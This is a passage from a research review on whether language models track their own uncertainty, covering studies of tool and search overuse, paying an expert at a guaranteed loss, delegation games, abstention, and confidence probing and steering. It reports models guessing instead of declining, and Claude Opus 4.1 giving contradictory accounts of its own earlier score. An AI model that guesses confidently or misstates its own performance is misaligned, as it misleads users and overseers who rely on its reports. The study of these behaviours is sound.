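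Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, based a test on this difference. They generated 200 outside-knowledge questions from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, which was, as far as they knew, after the training data of all their models ended. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. They also generated 200 inside-knowledge questions about well-known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Five commercial models answered every question once with their vendor's web search and once without it.

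Without search, every model got at least 98.5% of the inside-knowledge questions right, so it had almost nothing to gain from searching on them.

The researchers computed two scores, both between −1 and 1. The awareness score covers questions that require outside knowledge. With search available, a model gains a point if it searches and then answers correctly. It loses a point if it doesn't search and then abstains, answers wrongly, or gives a right answer for a reason that another language model judges to be wrong. All other outcomes count as zero, and the total is divided by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini searched and answered correctly on 154 of the 200 questions, and on 6 it neither searched nor answered correctly, which gives (154 − 6)/200 = 0.74. The score fell to 0.72 because the judging model rejected the reasons given for a few other answers.

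The integrity score covers inside-knowledge questions. A model gains a point if it answers correctly and explains its answer well without searching, and loses a point if it searches or abstains.

| | Searched, outside knowledge | Searched, inside knowledge | Awareness score | Integrity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
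| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of the 200 inside-knowledge questions. Their integrity scores are well below 1 mainly because the judge rated their explanations poorly. Without the judge's ratings, which nobody compared with human ratings, the scores are 0.98 and 0.97.

Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 outside-knowledge questions and answered 38 of those correctly. It abstained on 90 of the other 152, although a search would probably have found the answer. It may have registered that it lacked the information but did not search for it. A general habit of abstaining is unlikely to explain this, because without search it abstained on 43% of outside-knowledge questions and almost never on the others.

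The results for two products are unusable or nearly so. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software recorded a search on every question whether or not the model searched, so the table omits it. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 recorded searches, often remarking that the date was in the future or fictional. Its final answers may never have used the search results, and the researchers did not confirm that all the recorded searches took place.

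### Questions that mention a date

Explicit time cues, such as "2025", "November" or "recent", appeared in 58% of the outside-knowledge questions but in only 1 of the 200 inside-knowledge questions. A model could therefore look quite selective just by searching whenever a question contained one.

Time cues made searching more likely. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the outside-knowledge questions with a cue and 82% of those without, and Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%. GPT-5 mini's awareness score was 0.83 with a cue and 0.58 without, and Grok 4 Fast's was 0.85 and 0.57. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of those without, so nearly all of its few searches were on questions with a cue.

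Most models were also instructed to search only for "current, real-time information" or obscure facts, which may have made them more sensitive to dates. GPT-5 mini didn't receive this instruction because of a coding error, yet it also responded to time cues, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. Grok's instructions contained a stray sentence about invoices. These differences make it risky to compare the products. The results also can't show how stable each decision was, because each question was run only once.

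Even without a time cue, the two selective models searched on about four fifths of outside-knowledge questions and 1% of inside-knowledge ones. The drop in their scores may also exaggerate their reliance on cues. GPT-5 mini did not search on 17 outside-knowledge questions, about 15 of which had no cue, but it answered 11 of the 17 correctly. Some questions were easy to guess. For example, one asked when a company's share price had peaked in the past year, and the right answer was the latest date on the list.

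The remaining selectivity is not clear evidence of represented uncertainty, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. The outside-knowledge questions came from single sentences in news articles and often contained exact figures and company names. The inside-knowledge questions came from themes of one or two words and read like a general-knowledge quiz. A model that had learned to search when a question resembled news and to answer quiz-like questions from memory would do well on both scores.

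Responding to a date also doesn't show that a model lacks represented uncertainty. A date after the end of training is good evidence that information is missing, as the screen was in the tube experiments. An informative test would use questions that have a time cue but whose answers the model already knows, such as what the capital of France was in November 2025. A model that searches for this is probably responding to the date. The experiment had only one such question, so it could not test this.

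The models' abstentions when they had no search tool give some further evidence. The five models abstained on 43% to 77% of outside-knowledge questions and on at most 0.5% of the others. They were right on 69% to 79% of the outside-knowledge questions they answered, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5 mini answered about half of these questions without the tool, but searched on nearly all of them when it had one. Searching this often is reasonable if it takes little effort, because 28% of the model's answers without the tool were wrong.

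### Searching for what the model already knows

Other models use tools far less selectively. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines tool overuse as using a tool on a question the model could answer correctly without one. The overuse rate is the share of all questions on which this happens. On a set of school maths problems, it was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. Llama solved about 82% of the problems without tools, so it used one on roughly four fifths of the problems it could already solve. Its accuracy with tools was only about one percentage point higher.

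Overuse alone is weak evidence against represented uncertainty. A model that can use a calculator without penalty may be checking its answer, much as apes sometimes look into a tube after watching the food go in. Whether tool use rises with need matters more. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models averaged 0.93 tool uses on the simple problems in the same set, and only 0.05 to 0.15 more on the complex ones. However, strong models can solve nearly all of these problems, so the added complexity may hardly have increased their need for a tool.

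Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, dealt with this problem by measuring need separately for each model. They asked each model 817 factual questions ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted it as needing a search on that question. They then offered it a search tool. Their counts give these search rates:

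| | Searched when it needed to | Searched when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% |

All four models searched more when they needed to, but the differences are small compared with the gap between GPT-5 mini's 92% and 1%. The four models are much smaller than GPT-5 mini, and their questions come from a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may be wrong without being uncertain, in which case it would have no reason to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions were also much easier to sort, since nearly all were about something either very well known or very recent.

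A model might also register whether it needs a tool but fail to act on that information. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of six models, taken just before they began to respond, to predict whether each model would fail a task without tools. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models still used tools on many easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 of them.

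The probe may have been detecting the kind of task rather than the model's uncertainty. The tasks that needed a tool included multiplying numbers in the trillions and answering questions about invented people, which look different from calculating 235 × 48 or naming the capital of France. On medium-difficulty tasks, where the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the figures were slightly lower, at 83% to 91%. In Cheng and colleagues' work, similar probes were generally less accurate on factual questions than on arithmetic.

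Even if the signal tracks uncertainty, it may not guide action. Cheng and colleagues found that the activation direction that marked a need for a tool was nearly at right angles to the one that predicted a tool call. Most mismatches between need and action arose after the model had represented the need. Sun and colleagues got better decisions by using a program that reads the probe's output and starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. In that system, though, the program connects the signal to the action.

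Sun and colleagues also ran a rough version of the price-sensitivity test by telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Qwen3-4B skipped calls it needed, and each call skipped on a hard task reduced its accuracy more than twice as much as one skipped on an easy task. Llama-3.3-70B did better, making 0.51 fewer calls per easy task and 0.34 fewer per hard task, with almost no loss of accuracy on the hard ones.

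Some searches are wasteful even when the model is uncertain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes unanswerable questions and questions with false premises. In one example, a model without search correctly declines to answer, while a model with search looks for an answer and risks inventing one. Uncertainty is a good reason to search only if searching could settle the question, and these models don't seem to check whether it could.

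### When the searches stop helping

An agent also has to decide when to give up on a source. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and up to eight actions to answer questions that required two facts. In some runs, they replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. At each step, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

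The agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, and it then answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues also compared agents at the same step with different histories. An agent that weighs the evidence against a source should be more likely to stop after only useless results than after a mix of useless and useful ones. The four open-weight models were instead more likely to stop after the mix. This resembles the rule "look until you see food", which some apes did not follow. But those apes could work out where the food was, while an agent with five useless results has learned only that its source is bad and may still be quite uncertain of the answer.

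The initial prompt didn't mention a limit on searches, so the agents had little visible reason to stop. When the researchers stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth, and when the researchers doubled the limit, the same models answered on the sixteenth. These models stopped because of the limit rather than what they had found. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being told to.

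### Guessing instead of declining

If a model can't search, it can still admit that it doesn't have the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions from fields such as law and medicine. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate is therefore roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

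Models of similar overall ability can differ widely on this measure. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives these two models overall scores of 60 and 59 across a range of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, although *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave them the same score on an earlier version of the overall index.

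A low rate doesn't by itself mean that a model is good at telling what it knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 out of 100 questions right and about 5 wrong, while the firm's scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus may know more, or it may correctly answer some questions that Carbon would have declined.

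The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. It then rose to 59% in the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. Such large changes probably depend more on how developers train models to respond when unsure than on how much the models know. Two models could register their uncertainty equally well and still guess at very different rates if one answers whenever it has a plausible candidate and the other only when it is nearly sure.

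## Paying an expert for an answer

A web search rarely comes with a stated penalty or chance of success, so it is hard to work out how often a model should run one. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) told models both the penalty for consulting an expert and the expert's chance of being right. The study tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 2,291 four-option multiple-choice questions. On each question, a model could answer by itself or consult the expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned nothing, but the model lost points for consulting the expert even if the expert was wrong.

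The prompt gave the expert's accuracy as 60%, 80% or 95%, a fixed fee of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and a waiting cost at one of six levels from 0 to 1.5 points. Every model faced every question under all 54 combinations. No expert replied, because the researchers needed only the model's choice.

To get the highest expected score, a model should consult the expert if

*confidence* < *expert's accuracy* − *total cost*.

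Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0. A model has 0.70 confidence in its answer, and consulting an expert who is 80% accurate deducts 0.05 points. Asking yields 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 points on average and answering alone yields 0.70, so the model should ask. If the deduction is 0.15, asking yields only 0.65, so the model should answer alone. If the deduction is 1.5, the model should answer alone however unsure it is, because even a correct expert answer would leave it with −0.5 points.

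The researchers measured confidence separately, with a prompt that did not mention an expert. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), and rescaled them using other questions. After rescaling, confidence differed from accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, replying with a single digit, 1 to 4 for their own answer or 5 for the expert.

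### Asking when less confident

All seven models asked the expert more often when they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions where they were least confident, depending on the model, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth where they were most confident. The researchers estimated that, with the expert's accuracy and cost held fixed, going from 50% to 90% confidence cuts the odds of asking to about a third in the model with the weakest effect and a twentieth in the model with the strongest.

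People show a similar pattern. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021), 24 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. A correct final answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5, and participants could give up 1 point to hear from an adviser who was somewhat more accurate than they were. They asked about 80% of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. Confidence predicted whether they asked, but after accounting for confidence, the difficulty of the trial did not. The share of trials on which a person asked ranged from 1% to 79%. Advice always took 1 point, so the experiment does not show whether people would have stopped asking if they had to give up more.

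Part of the link between the models' confidence and their choice to ask the expert could come from the reply format. Suppose a model always gives the digit 5, which means asking the expert, a probability of 0.40 and divides the other 0.60 among its four possible answers. If it puts 90% of that share on one answer, that answer gets 0.54 and the model chooses it. If it puts only 50% there, the answer gets 0.30 and the model asks the expert. This model would ask more often when it was less confident, even though nothing in the process assesses whether the expert is worth consulting. Hampton's response-competition account similarly proposes that animals look only when they have no strong urge to reach.

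A second experiment makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Eight models either answered general-knowledge questions in their own words or called a tool to get an answer from a larger model, so asking the expert was no longer one of five numbered options. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence. One model always gave the same rating. The other seven still asked the expert more often when they reported lower confidence, though the link was weaker.

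### Asking at a guaranteed loss

The models responded to confidence but hardly responded to the terms of the offer in the way the rule requires. The table compares the rule with the choices of the seven models in the main experiment. Each range runs from the lowest value among the models to the highest.

| | Under the rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in asking when the waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | −10 to −16 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
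| Change in asking when the expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, at no cost | +42 to +72 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
| Share of trials with asking at a waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Share of trials with asking at a waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

Adding a small waiting cost raised asking by at least 12 percentage points in four of the seven models. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the seven, then asked on 84% of the questions it was most confident about, compared with at most 5% under the rule. Six of the seven asked more often at the highest waiting cost than with no waiting cost. By contrast, Call's apes looked less when looking took more effort.

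The models did not ask much more often when the expert was more accurate, so caring more about the right answer than about points does not seem to explain why they asked at a guaranteed loss. Reminding them to maximise the expected score did not remove the problem. With the reminder, Gemma-4-E4B-it asked 12 percentage points more often when the cost rose from 0 to 0.1, and 9.8 percentage points less often when it rose from 0.1 to 1.5.

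The seven models are not a fair sample for judging how common the error is, because the researchers included a model only if it asked on 5% to 95% of questions when an 80% accurate expert was free. This excluded models that almost never ask. They therefore also tested 46 models from nine developers with an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 asked on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 on clearly more than half.

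The other 18 models may also have made the error. The researchers tested some models on only 100 questions at each cost. A model that asked the expert about 10 of them would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it would not count among the 28. The models also replied in different formats, which makes them harder to compare.

The 46 include GPT-6 Sol and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as close to GPT-6 Astra in coding and professional work. You and colleagues plot how often these two models asked at each cost, but give no numbers for either and do not discuss them individually. They tested both models on 100 questions with an expert that was 80% accurate, and on a different set of 1,000 questions with one that was 95% accurate. A difference between a model's two curves could therefore come from the questions rather than the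 expert's accuracy.

### Could the models do the sums?

One possible explanation is that the models could not do the arithmetic. To test this, the researchers gave the seven models problems that had no knowledge questions and stated the model's own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking the expert.

The models could read most of the numbers. Six of the seven always identified the expert's accuracy correctly, all seven nearly always identified the cost, and they could tell which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time. They were less reliable at identifying the number for their own chance of being right, which they got correct between 53.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. They chose the action with the higher expected score in only 58.5% to 69.0% of the problems, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the prompt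 stated both expected scores, so that they only had to compare them, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Misreading their own chance of being right may explain some of the wrong choices, but even the models that read the numbers best often chose wrongly, so the models also had trouble combining the numbers.

These errors can't explain all of the asking. In another version of the question task, the prompt stated the expected score for consulting the expert. Introducing a cost still raised asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points. At a cost of 1.5, consulting an 80% accurate expert has an expected score of −0.7, which is worse, without any calculation, than the 0 points for a wrong answer. Yet raising the cost from 0.1 to 1.5 clearly reduced asking only in Qwen3-14B.

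When the researchers gave three models a table of both expected scores alongside science questions, the models' own answers became 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points less accurate under the original costs and wording. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. A model that chooses well between two stated scores may therefore still be unable to use them while answering a question.

Step-by-step reasoning makes models considerably better at working out when to involve a person, provided they are told the costs. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. If a wrong action costs four times as much as involving a person, the model should pass the case to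 a person whenever that accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time. Stating the costs raised this to only 63.9%, and reasoning alone did not help, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found much the same with Qwen3-8B. The model had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each box it checked before choosing reduced the prize's value. It followed the best policy in 94% of games when it could reason and the prompt stated each box's probability of holding the prize. This fell to 23% without the probabilities and 20% without reasoning.

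The model did less well when the probability concerned its own knowledge. On factual questions, looking up the answer cut the reward for a correct one by 35% to 90%. Without reasoning, the model looked up 97.7% of the answers, regardless of the size of the reduction. With reasoning, it looked up 61.4%, but the size of the reduction still had little effect. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the reduction and sometimes its own knowledge, but rarely stated its confidence as a number. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model often followed a simpler rule: answer if a plausible answer came to mind, and otherwise look it up. Much like the choices of the seven models, this rule depends on what the model knows but not on how much looking up the answer reduces the reward.

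### A habit of taking help

Alternatively, the offer of help may trigger a learned routine. Telling a model that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, gives it no reason to ask more often, but doing so increased asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. A free expert who is 80% accurate is worth exactly as much as a 95% accurate expert who costs 0.15, but Qwen3-4B asked 7.6 percentage points more often when accuracy and cost rose together from free help in this way.

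Wording also mattered in the experiment with the larger model. When the prompt described the delay as the state of a server, with 0.01 points deducted per second, Phi-4-mini-instruct asked on 69% of questions with no delay, 30% with a 20-second delay and 71% with a 150-second delay. A model that took the delay into account would ask less often at 20 seconds, as this one did, but would not ask more often again at 150 seconds.

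Training could produce a habit of this kind. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that the number of steps with a tool call rose by up to 65% during training. Qwen3-8B used tools an average of 2.2 times per question, even when it could answer the question correctly more than 80% of the time without tools.

As with the expert, a source's accuracy has a weak effect on how models treat advice they did not ask for. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. Models from three families moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was inaccurate or warned them not to trust it.

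A tendency to ask the expert unless the model is confident in its own answer explains more of the results than a simple habit of asking. The habit would not explain why the models asked more when they were less confident. The tendency would, and it would also produce a weak response to the expert's accuracy and requests that guarantee a loss. In this account, uncertainty affects the choice, but the model does not compare it with the price.

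This account doesn't explain why the models ask the expert more often when asking has a small cost. The prompts with and without the cost differed only in the number, so additional text about the expert can't be the cause. The models may treat a price as a sign of quality. Pescetelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice, and text written by people may contain the same association. No experiment here tests this idea.

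### Moving the cost between prompts

The researchers then used activation patching to look for the effect of the cost inside three of the models. They ran a model on the same question under two conditions, for example with no cost and with a cost of 0.1. They then copied the activations at one layer and one position in the text from the first run into the second, and did the same in the other direction. If those activations carry the effect of the cost, copying them should move the model's choice towards the one it made in the run they came from. The researchers measured the shift in how strongly the model favoured the expert over its own best answer, and compared it with the shift caused by random changes of the same size.

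They tried 36 combinations of model, position, type of change and setting. In 18 of them, copying activations in both directions had significant effects, each as expected. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying activations at either the cost figure or the end of the prompt, just before the model replied, reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. The effect of describing the cost as a wait appeared only at the end of the prompt.

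The price therefore influenced these two models' choices, but in the wrong direction. The first cost made Qwen3-4B ask 5.0 percentage points more often on these questions and SmolLM3-3B 1.2 points more often. The result at the cost figure is more informative than the one at the end of the prompt, where activations may already contain the choice. The copied activations differed in cost and wording but came from the same question, so the experiment does not show whether confidence causes a model to answer alone, which would require changing the confidence itself.

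### Training models to weigh the terms

You et al. also trained three of the models to make better choices, using three methods. One method directly rewarded a model for choices with a higher expected score, based on its confidence before training. The other two gave it target choices to imitate. On new questions, training cut regret, the expected points lost by not choosing the better option, by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

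Yet the trained models were less consistent. The researchers put combinations of accuracy and cost into groups of three that made the expert equally valuable, so a model should make the same choice for all three. The models chose inconsistently in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

Before training, the models were consistent because they hardly ever switched between asking and answering, even when the researchers varied the expert's value around a model's confidence. That consistency was therefore not a sign of good judgement. Training made the models respond to the terms, but they responded differently to accuracy, fees and waiting costs, even where these should have cancelled out.

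Two further versions of Qwen3-4B show how much regret a model can avoid without learning to weigh the terms. In one, the waiting cost stayed the same throughout training. In the other, the researchers mixed up the stated terms so that they no longer matched the choices the training rewarded. These versions cut regret by 51% and 56%, compared with 80% for the version given the same training with the correct terms. The two versions almost never switched between asking and answering as the expert's value changed.

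These two versions had probably learned mainly to ask less. When the researchers charged the model for answering by itself, which makes asking more attractive, both versions had higher regret than before training. Lower regret alone is therefore poor evidence that a model compares its uncertainty with the price.

Training on the calculation can give more consistent results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, worked out the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of involving a person. The model then made the right choice in almost every case, including cases from a subject not covered in the training. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to do the calculation with a number from the prompt, which does not require representing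 its own uncertainty.

### Letting a formula choose

In the general-knowledge experiment, the expert was Qwen3-32B, which had answered 64% of a separate set of questions correctly. The researchers kept its answers and those of the eight smaller models fixed, and changed only how the system chose between them. A program that applied the expected-score rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

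The program did no better using the model's confidence on each question than using a single figure for the model's overall accuracy. The single figure gave gains of 0.185 to 0.276 points. With it, the program made the same choice for every question under a given combination of terms, so it could not distinguish questions the model could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

The range of costs helps explain this. The researchers charged for asking in some conditions and for answering alone in others. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the charge was so large that the right choice was the same whatever the model's confidence. For example, if answering alone costs 0.45 points, the expected score for doing so is at most 0.55, even when the model is certain of its answer, compared with 0.64 for asking the expert. Over the range the researchers used, the models could have gained most of the available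 points just by taking the cost into account, so a narrower range would better test whether confidence in individual questions is useful.

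## Changing a model's internal confidence

When a model asks for help more often on questions where it is less confident, low confidence may not be the cause. Such questions tend to be obscure or oddly worded, and the wording alone could trigger the request. An experimenter can test this by altering the model's activations while keeping the question the same. The usual method, steering, adds a pattern of activations to those the model computes as it processes the text. If adding a pattern associated with high confidence makes the model ask for help less often, the wording can't explain the drop.

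Steering shows that a state can change a model's behavior, but not that it normally does, because a large change to the state may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. Steering also doesn't show what the state tracks.

### Confidence, familiarity and the state of the world

Suppose a visitor asks an agent which of four rooms in a museum holds a certain painting today. The agent's activations might represent how familiar the painting is, how likely the agent's best answer is to be right, or how likely the painting is to be in each room. The table shows how these can vary independently.

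| What the agent has to go on | Familiarity | Chance that "room A" is right | Chance of being right after checking room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous painting, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for rooms A to D | High | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Famous painting, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | High | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Obscure painting that a guard has just seen in room A | Low | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

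Suppose the painting has a 0.4 probability of being in room A and the same probability of being in room B. An agent that checks B, then names B if the painting is there and A otherwise, will be right 80% of the time. If the probability for B is only 0.2, the same strategy is right 60% of the time. The agent's confidence in its best answer before checking is 0.4 in both cases, so that confidence doesn't show how much checking B would help. Familiarity is an even worse guide, because it is high when the agent doesn't know the room and low when it does.

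A confidence signal could still count as represented uncertainty even though it can't direct the search. Familiarity doesn't count, because what the guard saw changes how uncertain the answer is but not how famous the painting is.

### Passing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to rule out surface cues without altering activations. The approach comes from research on animals that can decline a hard test. Because a model can copy introspective language from its training text, Ackerman studied the models' choices in two games instead of their self-reports.

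Before the Delegate Game, each model answered 447 science questions and 500 factual ones by itself, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The game's prompt then showed it 50 of these questions and whether a fictional teammate had answered each correctly. For each new question, the model could either answer or pass the question to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's score. A model that can use its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong itself.

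A model could also do this by judging how hard a question looks. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, type of answer, length and the share of characters that weren't letters. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman measured the remaining link with a partial correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

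Even with these controls, many of the 17 models passed more often on questions they had got wrong, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions.

Correctness is a poor measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the probabilities they gave the possible answers in the first test. Entropy predicted the models' choices better than correctness did, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The probabilities come from the network's last layer, so a model can't use them while it is choosing. Ackerman suggests that a related signal earlier in the network guides the choice, but this is an inference from behaviour.

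The models used this signal badly. GPT-5 without extended reasoning was the least likely to pass questions to its teammate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever outscored what the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. Surface cues often predicted a model's choices as well as its confidence did, and nearly 30% of the cues that mattered pointed toward the wrong choice. For example, several models were more likely to pass a factual question to their teammate if its answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude Opus 4.1's occasional explanations of its choices support Ackerman's distrust of self-reports, since it put its own earlier score at 11 out of 50 in one and 32 out of 50 in another.

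Possible answers might also compete with the option to pass, much as the digits for answers might compete with the digit for the expert. In another version of the game, the models first stated only whether they would answer, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained, so such competition can't fully explain it.

In the Second Chance Game, a model saw a question from the first test again, without the answer it had given. Ackerman told the model that this answer had been wrong, which was not always true, and instructed it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model had to anticipate what it would have answered. Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, in which the model was told that its answer had been lost and was asked to choose again.

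Success at this game would be evidence of metacognition, because a model needs information about its own answers to succeed. Many models changed their answers more often than with the neutral prompt, but even the best achieved only about half the increase needed for perfect performance. Guessing at random, choosing implausible options or varying their answers more could also have produced the increase. On the multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies explained.

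### Steering a model towards or away from an answer

Researchers at Google DeepMind altered the confidence signal directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They collected the rescaled answer probabilities and a verbal rating, for which each model saw its own answer in a separate prompt and chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

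The models were then given the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. They were told that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

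For the steering experiment, the researchers used Gemma, whose activations they could read and alter. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly favoured its answer over declining and 25 on which it hardly did. They subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. They added this difference, or its negative, to Gemma's activations while it processed 500 new questions.

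Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The questions and instructions were the same throughout, so no surface cue can explain the difference. Gemma answered almost three times as many questions at the high-confidence extreme as at the low-confidence one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

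The researchers may have altered Gemma's tendency to decline rather than its confidence. They chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of declining, so the difference between the groups may reflect both. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from declining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to a choice. But Gemma declines exactly when declining has the highest probability, so attributing 67% to that shift comes close to restating that its choices changed. Using a pattern taken from questions with no option to decline would be a cleaner test.

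The researchers examined Gemma's activations on such questions just before it answered. A probe recovered 58% of the variation in its answer probabilities and 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings. At the end of the question, before the four options appeared, the activations predicted almost nothing. The signal therefore depends on how the model processes the options, not just on the question's topic or wording.

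This signal may be only loosely related to accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the activations ranked them correctly only 59% of the time. For the answer probabilities, the paper reports 62% in this analysis but 81% in its description of the calibration, so it is hard to tell how closely confidence followed accuracy.

In all four models, the verbal ratings helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. The researchers see this as consistent with metacognition, since the model had to assess its own earlier answer. Carruthers's first-order reading is still possible, because the chance that a scientist won a prize is a fact about the scientist, not the model.

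The researchers also told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose and less often when it was more confident, and the two effects were about equally strong. But it was too cautious, declining half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%.

If a model follows the instruction exactly, a one-point rise in its confidence should offset a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset a rise of 1.05 points in DeepSeek, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.80 in GPT-4o and 0.66 in Gemma. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made the model decline most often at the highest threshold.

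These models responded to a threshold much more sensibly than the models that could pay an expert responded to the expert's accuracy and price. A threshold is easier to use because the prompt states how confident the model has to be, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Activation patching in the expert task changed the effect of the price, whereas steering Gemma was an attempt to change the confidence that a model should weigh against that price.

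### Making a bandit agent less decided

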